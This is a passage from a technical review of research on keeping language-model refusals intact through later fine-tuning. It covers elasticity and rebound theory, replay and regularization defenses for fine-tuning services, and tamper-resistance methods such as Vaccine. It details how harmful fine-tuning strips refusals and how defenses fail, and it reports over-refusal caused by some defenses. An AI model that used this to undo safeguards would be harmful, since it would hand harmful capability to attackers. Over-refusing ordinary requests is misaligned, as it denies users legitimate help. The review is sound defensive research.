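A behavior might be harder to overwrite when more training examples support it. Suppose n examples support a behavior and someone adds m examples of the opposite. A model that matches the proportions in its data gives the behavior a probability of n/(n + m). The loss on the original examples rises by log(1 + m/n), or about m/n when m is much smaller than n. A hundred contrary examples would add 0.095 to the loss for a behavior with 1,000 supporting examples, but only 0.0001 for one with a million.

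The theorem reaches a similar result in a more general setting. It has a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller disturbance D₃ (later fine-tuning). With γ₁ and γ₂ as normalized measures of how well the model compresses the first two,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where l = |D₃|/|D₂| and k = |D₁|/|D₂|

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes roughly 1,000 times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, within a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weak spring, which represents the alignment data, much further than the stiff one.

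The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model trains on all three datasets together and reproduces their combined proportions.
- The datasets don't overlap and are statistically independent.
- The probabilities within each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, which has a few very large values and many small ones, with the same parameters for all three.
- The disturbance is much smaller than the alignment data, which are much smaller than the pretraining data.

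Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as their main theoretical limitation, but the first two assumptions seem more doubtful. Real fine-tuning comes last and usually uses only its own data. The pretraining data are no longer in the loss, so their size can matter only through their earlier effect on the weights. An attacker's data are also not independent of the refusal data, because they contain the opposite answers to the same kind of request. The definitions contain a slip too. The normalized measure is a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse. The theorem therefore supports the ratio between the two changes better than their direction.

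The experiments don't depend on the proof. In the first, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. They take this as evidence that models resist moving away from pretraining. Another explanation may be that a version with more fine-tuning fits such answers more easily.

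In the second experiment, which is closer to an attack, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative movie reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and leveled off lower than those of models trained on fewer. A higher starting score leaves more room to fall, but it wouldn't explain a lower final score. If this result holds generally, a developer can't make refusals last just by training on more examples of the same kind.

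The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). The size comparison is hard to interpret because larger models tend to learn many things from fewer examples. The TinyLlama comparison is easier to interpret because the number of weights stays the same. The pattern also appeared when the researchers trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second, so elasticity does not seem specific to safety.

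*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples. But the amount of data can't fully explain which dispositions last, since small conflicting datasets can override much larger midtraining corpora.

### Rebound and driving forces

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains the return to earlier behavior without referring to the size of the pretraining data. It starts from the alignment score S, the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, such as refusing a harmful request, and works out how one step of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) changes S.

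The simplest case has answers of a single token and assumes that raising the score of one token has no direct effect on the others. Then

ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

rebound force = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of token i in the training data. The model gives token i probability aᵢ among its aligned answers and bᵢ among its other answers. The driving force measures whether the training data look more like the model's aligned answers or its other answers. The rebound force depends only on the model's current behavior. It exists because each update raises the scores of the tokens in the data and lowers the score of every token in proportion to its current probability.

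The sum of squares measures how concentrated the answers are. It is 1 if the model always refuses in the same way and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its other answers are varied enough to have a sum of 0.01. Suppose also that the new data resemble neither kind of answer, so the driving force is zero. The rebound force is then −0.899 with one refusal and −0.089 with ten. The model with one refusal would start to lose its refusal behavior about ten times as fast as the model with ten.

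For full answers, the formula adds up these terms over all token positions and includes a matrix called a kernel. The kernel measures how much training on one token in one context changes the scores of tokens in other contexts. Huang and colleagues assume that the relative pattern in this matrix stays about the same during fine-tuning. This assumption is plausible for short runs on limited data, but they say it is unclear whether it holds at industrial scale.

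To test the prediction about concentration, the researchers built four sets of refusals to the same harmful requests. The first used one fixed sentence and the second used ten. The third used refusals written by another model, and the fourth rewrote those in ten styles, such as poetic or technical. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then trained each resulting model on either harmful answers or the harmless Alpaca instructions. Models trained on more uniform refusals started with lower safety rates. Even when compared at equal safety rates, they lost safety faster with both kinds of later data.

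Labunets had shown that varied first words make refusals harder to remove by deleting a direction, and in this experiment, variety also slowed their loss under fine-tuning. However, the researchers tested the models on requests from their training data, and could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size. Variety also affects only how fast refusals disappear, and an attacker can choose data with a strong driving force or train for longer.

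The rebound force works in both directions. Huang and colleagues trained models on bad advice until they gave harmful answers to unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). A few training steps on good advice then removed most of the bad behavior. In the safety experiments, the models returned quickly to their starting point no matter how long the first stage of training lasted.

But the models did not return to exactly the same state. The researchers took versions of Gemma-2-2B whose safety rate had fallen back to its original level and measured the probability that these models gave to the safe answers from the first stage. In one run, the original model gave each token of those answers a typical probability of 25%. After safety training and its reversal, the figure was 32% if the safety training had lasted 128 steps and 35% if it had lasted 1,024. Models with more safety training also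 relearned the safe behavior faster. A pull toward pretraining can't by itself explain why models with the same behavior differed according to their history. A behavioral test can therefore miss a tendency, including a bad one, that a little training would bring back.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In the single-token formula, the two forces cancel if the training data have the same distribution as the model's own answers. This suggests that training on a model's own outputs disturbs it less, and several studies have found this. Most reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the current model generates the answers it learns from, while supervised fine-tuning usually takes its answers from people or another model.

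Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their other abilities. To find out why, the researchers built a small network that classified digits and clothing, and trained it further on the digits alone. The best predictor of how much it forgot about clothing was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned network, measured on the new task:

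forgetting ≈ f(KL(p_original ‖ p_fine-tuned))

A quadratic function of the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%, and changes in activations did little better. Divergence is a convenient predictor because a developer can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

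Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the original because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning that keeps only the correct answers would move the probabilities to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Training on the answers of an annotator who always writes B would move them to 0 and 1. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second, though both new models are always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution with the smallest such divergence.

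The algorithm seems to matter less than the answers it leads to. In the digit task, supervised training on a calculated closest correct solution made the network forget even less than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning also did as well as reinforcement learning itself.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) confirms the difference between the methods on more models and tasks. The table gives its results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. The loss elsewhere is an average over other tasks, including two safety tests, and a negative loss means that the model improved.

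| New task | Supervised: gain / loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues also attribute the difference to on-policy data. Removing the usual KL penalty from reinforcement learning had little effect in most cases. Supervised training on answers the model generated before training still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch prevented most of it.

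They found a much weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52. A linear fit with that correlation explains about 27% of the variation, compared with the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues got with a curve. KL divergence distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised training, but it was a poor predictor of differences in forgetting within supervised training. When a small Llama model learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers, the divergence was 39 and its performance on other tasks fell by 35 points. When it learned from a larger model's answers, the divergence was higher, at 48, but performance fell by only 29 points.

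Two other papers also weaken the case for the law. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six runs for each model and task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that divergence alone doesn't fully predict forgetting, and that reinforcement learning preserves more of the model's internal circuits but learns the new task more slowly. KL divergence is probably best treated as a useful warning sign, since nobody has shown how a shift on the new task harms performance on old ones.

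Theoretical work suggests why supervised training does more harm than reinforcement learning. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that training a simple classifier on correct examples can still cause forgetting, because fitting the examples' style also shifts the classifier's old decision boundary. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behavior as two separate clusters of answers. Supervised training on new data alone eventually reduces the old cluster's weight to zero, whereas reinforcement learning barely disturbs the old cluster if the two are far apart. The reinforcement learning result assumes a training target that explicitly includes the old behavior, which builds in some of the protection.

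Models can also forget during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues saw this in a simulation when the new behavior was very different from anything the model already did. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks math and coding problems that models learned to solve and then became unable to solve.

These comparisons all concern the method used for later training. A company that trains its own model further, or runs a fine-tuning service, can choose a method that causes less forgetting. But an attacker who has the weights can choose supervised training on harmful answers, so the existence of gentler methods doesn't protect the model's refusals.

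An attacker's use of reinforcement learning would not necessarily help the defender. The studies measured side effects on tasks that the new training did not target, but a reward for harmful answers would target refusals directly. Because the method is gentle on untargeted abilities, it would preserve the ones the attacker wants to use. If the model never complies, there are no harmful answers to reward, but a few supervised steps could produce the first ones.

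## Regularization and data mixing during later fine-tuning

Whoever runs the later training can add a term to the loss to substitute for the missing refusal examples. Researchers in continual learning, the study of training one network on a series of tasks, first developed several ways to do this for image classifiers and game-playing networks. Some methods penalize differences from the old model, and others train on old examples again.

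### Five ways to protect an earlier task

A model with a single weight w shows the trade-off. Suppose refusal training left w at 0, and the refusal loss is 4w²/2. The new task's loss is (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. Plain fine-tuning considers only the new loss, so it ends at w = 1, where the refusal loss is 2. With the refusal loss added as a penalty, training minimizes

(w − 1)²/2 + 4w²/2

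The slope of this sum is (w − 1) + 4w, which is zero at w = 0.2, so training stops there. The refusal loss is then just 0.08, but the new task's loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.32.

A network with many weights can often find a better compromise, because some weights matter little to the old task. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, uses this fact. Its loss is

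L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ* is the old weights, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the importance of weight i, measured as the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight. Near a minimum of the old loss, Fᵢ approximates the curvature of that loss, so EWC penalizes the increase in the old loss that this curvature predicts, ignoring interactions between weights. In the example, F is 4. A second weight that the old task didn't use would have an F of 0 and could change without penalty.

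When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to every weight of a digit classifier equally, it mostly kept the old task but could not properly learn the next one. With EWC, which penalizes changes to the more important weights more heavily, it learned both. EWC needs no old examples once it has the importance values, but it stores the old weights and, as *Continual Learning* (2020) explains, one importance value per weight. For full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights, it stores 14 billion extra numbers.

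Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalizes changes in outputs instead of weights. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, run the new task's inputs through the old network, record its outputs, and add a penalty for departing from them:

L = L_new + λ D(recorded outputs, current outputs)

D measures the distance between the two sets of outputs. The method stores no old data, and training is only slightly slower than ordinary fine-tuning. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new inputs may represent the old task poorly. For example, a set of school mathematics problems contains no harmful requests, so matching the old outputs on it constrains refusals only indirectly.

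The KL penalty common in language-model training works in much the same way, with KL divergence as the distance. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that it needs little extra memory with LoRA. Switching off LoRA's learned correction restores the original model, so computing the penalty takes one more pass through the same network.

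Gradient projection leaves the new loss alone and edits the updates. In A-GEM, from *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* by Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), the training program keeps a sample of old examples and computes their gradient g_old at every step. If it conflicts with the new task's gradient, the program removes the conflicting part:

g = g_new − (g_new · g_old / g_old · g_old) g_old

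For example, if g_old is (1, 0) and g_new is (−2, 1), the corrected gradient is (0, 1), which to a first approximation leaves the old loss unchanged. An earlier version, GEM, enforced a separate constraint for each old task and had to solve an optimization problem at every step. A-GEM uses one constraint on the average loss over old tasks, which is much faster but allows one old task to get worse if others improve. Most of A-GEM's extra computation goes to the second gradient.

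*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses projection in the opposite direction, applying it during safety training to protect a model's general abilities as it learns to refuse. The method is lightweight compared with large-scale replay, but still needs an occasional reference gradient.

Experience replay is the simplest of the five. It stores old examples with their correct answers and mixes them into the new training data, so the loss becomes L_new + β L_old. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) reports that replaying a very small store of examples outperformed more elaborate methods of the time, with little extra computation. The network still generalized to other examples from the old tasks, even though it trained on the same few repeatedly.

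Dark experience replay (DER) stores the old model's logits with each example. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to the possible outputs before it converts them into probabilities. The loss in Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, is

L = L_new + α ‖z − h(x)‖²

where z is the stored logits for example x and h(x) is the current ones. A variant called DER++ also includes the ordinary replay term. A language model has one logit for every entry in its vocabulary at every position, so a refusal of 100 tokens from Llama-2, with its vocabulary of 32,000, takes 3.2 million numbers to store. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) had already combined replay with imitation of the past model in reinforcement learning.

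On image tasks, DER did far better than a version of EWC. Buzzega and colleagues suspect that measurements of a weight's importance during one task become unreliable as later tasks change the network.

### Refusals in a fine-tuning service

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested such methods for a fine-tuning service. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on school mathematics, movie-review sentiment, or Python programming. For A-GEM and DER, they also supplied safety examples equal to 5% of the customer's data (250 or 500 examples).

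The table gives the results for harmless customer data. Each cell shows the attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, followed by the score on the new task, both in percent.

| Method | Mathematics | Movie reviews | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
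| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

EWC failed to prevent most of the damage in mathematics, and in Python it cut the score on the new task by more than half. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* also reports that EWC made a Llama-3.1 model less safe. EWC measures the importance of each weight separately, which may be too crude to preserve refusals.

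The success of LwF is more surprising because it used no safety examples during the later training. Alssum and colleagues kept the model's last hidden states (the activations just before its output) steady instead of its output probabilities. Keeping these thousands of values steady on every training input may restrict the weights enough to protect behavior on other inputs too.

The researchers then replaced part of the customer's data with harmful requests and harmful answers, which makes the experiment a contradiction test. The next table shows attack success on the mathematics task by the share of harmful data. It also includes Lisa, an existing defense that uses safety data during fine-tuning.

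| Method | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful | Over-refusal at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 3.0% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| DER | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 14.4% |

A-GEM reached 16.6% at the lowest share of harmful data, and the researchers did not pursue it further. They attribute its failure to the direct conflict between the two objectives. SafeInstr, an existing defense that mixes in safety examples, reached 5.8%.

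LwF's collapse between 10% and 20% harmful data may be less sudden than it looks. Its attack success rates for harmless data and for 10% harmful data are identical on all three tasks (2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%), which would be an unlikely coincidence and may be a copying error. The failure at higher shares makes sense because, on a harmful request, one part of the loss rewards the harmful answer while the other rewards staying close to a model that would refuse, and LwF has no separate refusal examples to push the model toward refusing.

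Reducing the number of examples DER used from 250 to 50 raised attack success at 10% harmful data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. In tests on two other model families, which covered only mathematics, DER reduced attack success from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B. LwF left both models less safe than DER did and lowered Mistral's mathematics score from 49.8% to 36.6%.

Some of DER's 14.4% over-refusal may have come from the original safety training, because the comparison doesn't include the model from just before the customer's fine-tuning.

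### Replaying the right answer or the old answer

Replay can train a model on the correct answers to stored requests, as ordinary replay does, or train it to match the old model's logits on those requests. The results differ where the old model made mistakes. If it refused a harmful request only 70% of the time, ordinary replay pushes the refusal rate toward 100%, while matching the old logits keeps it near 70%.

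Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured the two effects separately. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three harmless tasks in turn: completing Python code, summarizing news in German, and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The store held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. The loss was

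L = L_task + β × (cross-entropy on the stored answers) + α × (squared distance from the original logits)

Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives plain fine-tuning, supervised replay, logit matching (DER), or replay and logit matching together (DER++). The table gives averages over three task orders. Over-refusal here is the share of 500 hard look-alike requests that the model refused.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
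|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Logit matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Compared with the original Mistral, supervised replay cut attack success by 51.1 points and raised over-refusal by 53.4. Logit matching cut attack success by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. So logit matching prevented the damage from fine-tuning, but the model still complied with almost half of the harmful requests.

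This probably explains why DER looked so much better in *Unforgotten Safety*. The model there had just been through safety training, so its old behavior was worth keeping, unlike Mistral's. In Llama, logit matching preserved both low attack success and a habit of refusing most of the hard look-alikes.

The original Llama already refused so many of these look-alikes that the table understates how much supervised replay increases refusals of harmless requests. On an easier set, the original model refused 4.8% of harmless requests, compared with 24.9% after supervised replay, 4.5% after logit matching and 10.5% after both. Scores on the three new tasks hardly differed between the methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would not notice the extra refusals.

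Task order strongly affected the damage from plain fine-tuning. Across all six orders, final attack success ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% for Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% for Llama. The worst results came when science questions were the last task. Training Llama on those questions as the first task raised attack success only to 10.4%, while the two orders that ended with them averaged 47.7%. Testing each task alone would therefore have missed much of the danger. With both kinds of replay, every order ended below the original model's attack success rate, averaging 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama.

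Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured how well the refusal direction in each model's activations survived, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Their results show that similarity to the old direction is a poor proxy for safety. On Mistral, logit matching kept the direction almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.976, but the attack success rate was 46.7%. Supervised replay changed the direction much more, to a similarity of 0.718, and attack success was 1.0%. Plain fine-tuning changed it about as much, to 0.737, but attack success was 69.6%.

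On Llama, removing the model's own refusal direction eliminated 71% of refusals after logit matching but only 6% after supervised replay. Supervised replay might have made refusals depend on more than one direction, but the researchers examined only one layer, and another direction or layer could explain the result. They used only harmless training data for the new tasks and did not test attacks adapted to the defense.

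### Choosing what to replay

A store made up mainly of refusals teaches a model to refuse, so adding harmless examples should reduce over-refusal. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cut the share of harmful requests in the mixture from 70% to 50%, Mistral's over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points and attack success rose by 1 to 6, though they tested only two task orders. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar trade-off during safety training itself. In an 8-billion-parameter model, adding one harmless prompt written like a jailbreak for every harmful prompt reduced refusals of such harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%, but raised attack success by 3.0 to 4.8 points.

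Adding more safety data is less reliable. *DataRx* (2026) reports that larger shares of safety data generally increased over-refusal and sometimes raised the attack success rate, perhaps because the model overfit to the particular risks in the sample. Some systems check the model's behavior during training and adjust the replay mixture accordingly. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) notes that such a system cannot protect against attack styles that its checks don't cover.

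Language is one gap of this kind. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier then flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning, but the researchers detected no change in English. The Korean rate rose just as much without any Korean training data. Adding five copies of 47 of the model's own refusals to the training data reduced the damage more than a gradient-projection method did, but led to more over-refusal.

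Nikkumbh and colleagues also had three native Korean speakers judge the answers without knowing which model had written each one. The speakers confirmed the increase but found it only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier reported. After fine-tuning, the classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts. *Unforgotten Safety* and the study of replay both relied on automatic judges, so small differences in their figures deserve little weight. But an error as large as the classifier's could not explain the difference between 76.7% and 2.3%.

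### Six objectives and the training budget

A developer who has no safety examples to mix in might still choose a gentler training objective. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six of them on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains on example answers in the usual way.
- KL-regularized fine-tuning adds a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs.
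- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favor one answer over another.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines such preferences with supervised training.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a tag, such as one for safe behavior, before each request.
- Inoculation prompting adds instructions to misbehave to some training requests, so that the model associates bad behavior with those instructions.

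The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune several models with 2 to 9 billion weights, and tested them with five kinds of jailbreak prompt. At 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the choice of objective made little difference to attack success. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, attack success differed between objectives, and had risen most steeply for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 8.7% and a mathematics score of 60.0% with ORPO, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% with inoculation prompting, which most developers would probably prefer.

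The averages over all budgets fit this account less well. On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning averaged 8.5%, and only ORPO did better, at 6.8%. Inoculation prompting averaged 10.1% and KL-regularized training 11.5%, the worst of the six. Both sets of results can be true if the ranking of methods reverses as the budget grows. On the other three subjects, the margins of error were larger than the differences between methods.

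The comparison isn't quite even, because DPO and ORPO used unsafe answers as examples of what to avoid, which gave them safety information that plain supervised training lacked. It also provides little evidence about strong KL penalties, because the penalty's weight was 0.001, so a divergence of 1 would add only 0.001 to the loss. The published formula subtracts the divergence, which would reward drift, but the sign is probably a misprint because the text calls the term a penalty.

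Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave the models personality questions about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting gave more answers matching these traits. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no measurable change. Inoculation prompting therefore helped against jailbreaks at large budgets but didn't prevent this personality drift, so the two need to be measured separately.

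KL regularization had clearer benefits and a clearer drawback in experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, who trained models on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, that can cause emergent misalignment. The KL penalty largely prevented the misalignment. But the models also had trouble learning a harmless arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behavior, because the penalty applies to useful changes as well as harmful ones.

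A form of data mixing worked best overall in their tests. They scored ordinary instruction examples by how much less likely the answers were under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned one, and mixed in those with the largest relative gaps. They left out refusals, which made up many of the top examples and made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. Randomly chosen examples prevented less of the misalignment and did more harm to coherence.

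### What happens when the protection stops

All these methods work only while the training program applies them. In the one-weight example, the penalty holds w at 0.2. If someone then continues training without it, the loss is (w − 1)²/2 again and w moves toward 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so w reaches 0.72 after 10 steps and 0.97 after 30. A model that skipped the penalized training would start at 0 instead of 0.2 and reach only 0.65 after 10 steps, so the earlier penalty does not slow the later training.

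Replay has the same limit. Once the stored refusals are removed, their gradient no longer opposes the gradient from the new data, and A-GEM has nothing to compare the new gradient with. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that KL regularization suppresses broad misalignment, but that the misalignment appears after very little training without the penalty. Neither *Unforgotten Safety* nor the study of replay tested what happens when a protected model is trained further without protection.

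These methods therefore suit a company that runs a fine-tuning service or trains its own model in several stages. The company can keep a few hundred safety examples, mix them into every fine-tuning run, and check for over-refusal before it releases the model. The evidence only covers customers whose uploads contain up to 30% ordinary harmful data, and a customer who designed the data to defeat DER might be more successful.

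Someone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the regularization penalty and the stored examples when fine-tuning, so these methods don't protect a released model.

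## Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker controls everything about later training except the starting weights. The developer therefore looks for weights that work normally for honest users but cause harmful training to either make little progress or wreck the model.

### Two aims and four kinds of loss

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense can succeed by preventing either. Of the fifteen defenses that Zloczower and colleagues sorted this way, twelve use "anchoring", which is meant to keep harmful behavior hard to learn. The other three use "self-destruction", which allows harmful training but is meant to make it destroy the model's general abilities.

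Zloczower and colleagues also sorted the defenses by the loss that the developer minimizes before release. Every version starts from an alignment loss:

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

L_s is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and L_c is low when it handles ordinary ones well. Without L_c, a developer could make the model highly resistant to harmful fine-tuning by making it useless. The defenses differ in what they add to this loss.

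| What the developer adds | Aim | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stability when something disturbs the weights or activations | Anchoring | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Removal of information about harmful text | Anchoring | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| A penalty measured after a simulated attack | Anchoring, except for CTRAP | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
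| A link between harmful training and loss of ability | Self-destruction | SEAM, SDD |

Some placements in the taxonomy are debatable. AntiDote trains against weight changes that a second network generates, and the taxonomy lists it under stability in the tables but discusses it with the simulated attacks in the text. LoX involves no training. It extends the weight change that safety training produced along that change's main directions.

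The resistance figures below come from the papers that proposed the methods. Later tests by other researchers found several of the defenses much weaker than reported.

### Stability under disturbance

The stability defenses minimize

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ)

Here Δ is a set of allowed disturbances, such as all those up to a certain length, and δ is the one that does the most damage. The number λ sets how much ordinary performance counts. If the first term is low, the model stays aligned under every disturbance in the set. VAA and SAM-unlearning disturb the weights, while Vaccine disturbs the activations.

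Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, started from an observation about fine-tuning services. When a customer's data contained harmful examples, fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on the original refusal data, and a larger share of harmful examples caused a larger shift. They suspected that this drift was what broke the refusals, so they trained the model to refuse while its activations were being pushed around. Each training step has three parts:

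1. Run a batch of harmful requests with safe answers through the model, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at every layer.
2. Turn these gradients g₁ to g_L into one disturbance per layer, εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖, where ρ sets the total length.
3. Run the same batch again with the disturbances added, and update the weights to lower the resulting loss.

Suppose a model has two activations and their gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. With ρ = 2, the disturbance is (1.2, 1.6), which raises the loss by about 2 × 0.5 = 1. To a first approximation, no other disturbance of that length would raise it more. Random noise worked worse in the experiments. At one setting, it left 56.0% of answers to harmful requests unsafe and cut accuracy on the customer's task to 73.8%. With the calculated disturbance, 49.0% of answers were unsafe and accuracy was 93.6%.

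The second pass roughly doubled the time per step for Llama-2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and added 0.12 gigabytes to the roughly 38 gigabytes of memory already in use. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) still criticizes the method's memory use, because it must hold activations, gradients and disturbances for all layers at once. The paper's variant, T-Vaccine, disturbs only some layers, favoring those with large gradients on harmful data.

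In the main test, a customer fine-tuned the model to classify movie reviews, training on 1,000 examples for 20 epochs (4,000 steps). The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning for each share of harmful examples in the customer's data.

| Alignment method | None harmful | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 48.6% | 52.6% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
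| Vaccine | 42.4% | 42.8% | 48.2% | 56.6% |

Accuracy on the reviews averaged 93.4% with Vaccine and 94.4% without it. Vaccine's safety benefit was modest and mostly gone when 20% of the data was harmful. The Vaccine model also apparently gave unsafe answers 43.8% of the time before the customer's training began. The experiment therefore shows how much worse a weakly aligned model became, but it doesn't show that a well-aligned model would stay safe.

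Vaccine's loss covers only activation changes of total length ρ or less. An attacker who trains for longer, or with a larger learning rate, can push the activations past that limit. A larger ρ covers larger changes. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 2 to 10, unsafe answers fell from 49.0% to 44.2%, but accuracy on the reviews also fell, from 93.6% to 89.0%. Vaccine also trains only on refusals, so it isn't designed to remove the model's harmful abilities.

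Latent adversarial training is closely related to Vaccine, and other studies often use it as a baseline. For each harmful request, it searches for a small disturbance of the activations that makes the model comply, then trains the weights so that the model refuses despite it. The search usually takes several gradient steps, while Vaccine takes one. A targeted version steers the model toward a particular harmful answer. On harmless requests, the developer trains the model without any disturbance, either on good answers or to match its earlier outputs, which preserves its ordinary behavior. The method was meant for failures that developers can't list in advance, such as new jailbreak prompts. It has the same weakness as Vaccine, because training covers only disturbances of limited size around the released weights.

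### Removing harmful information

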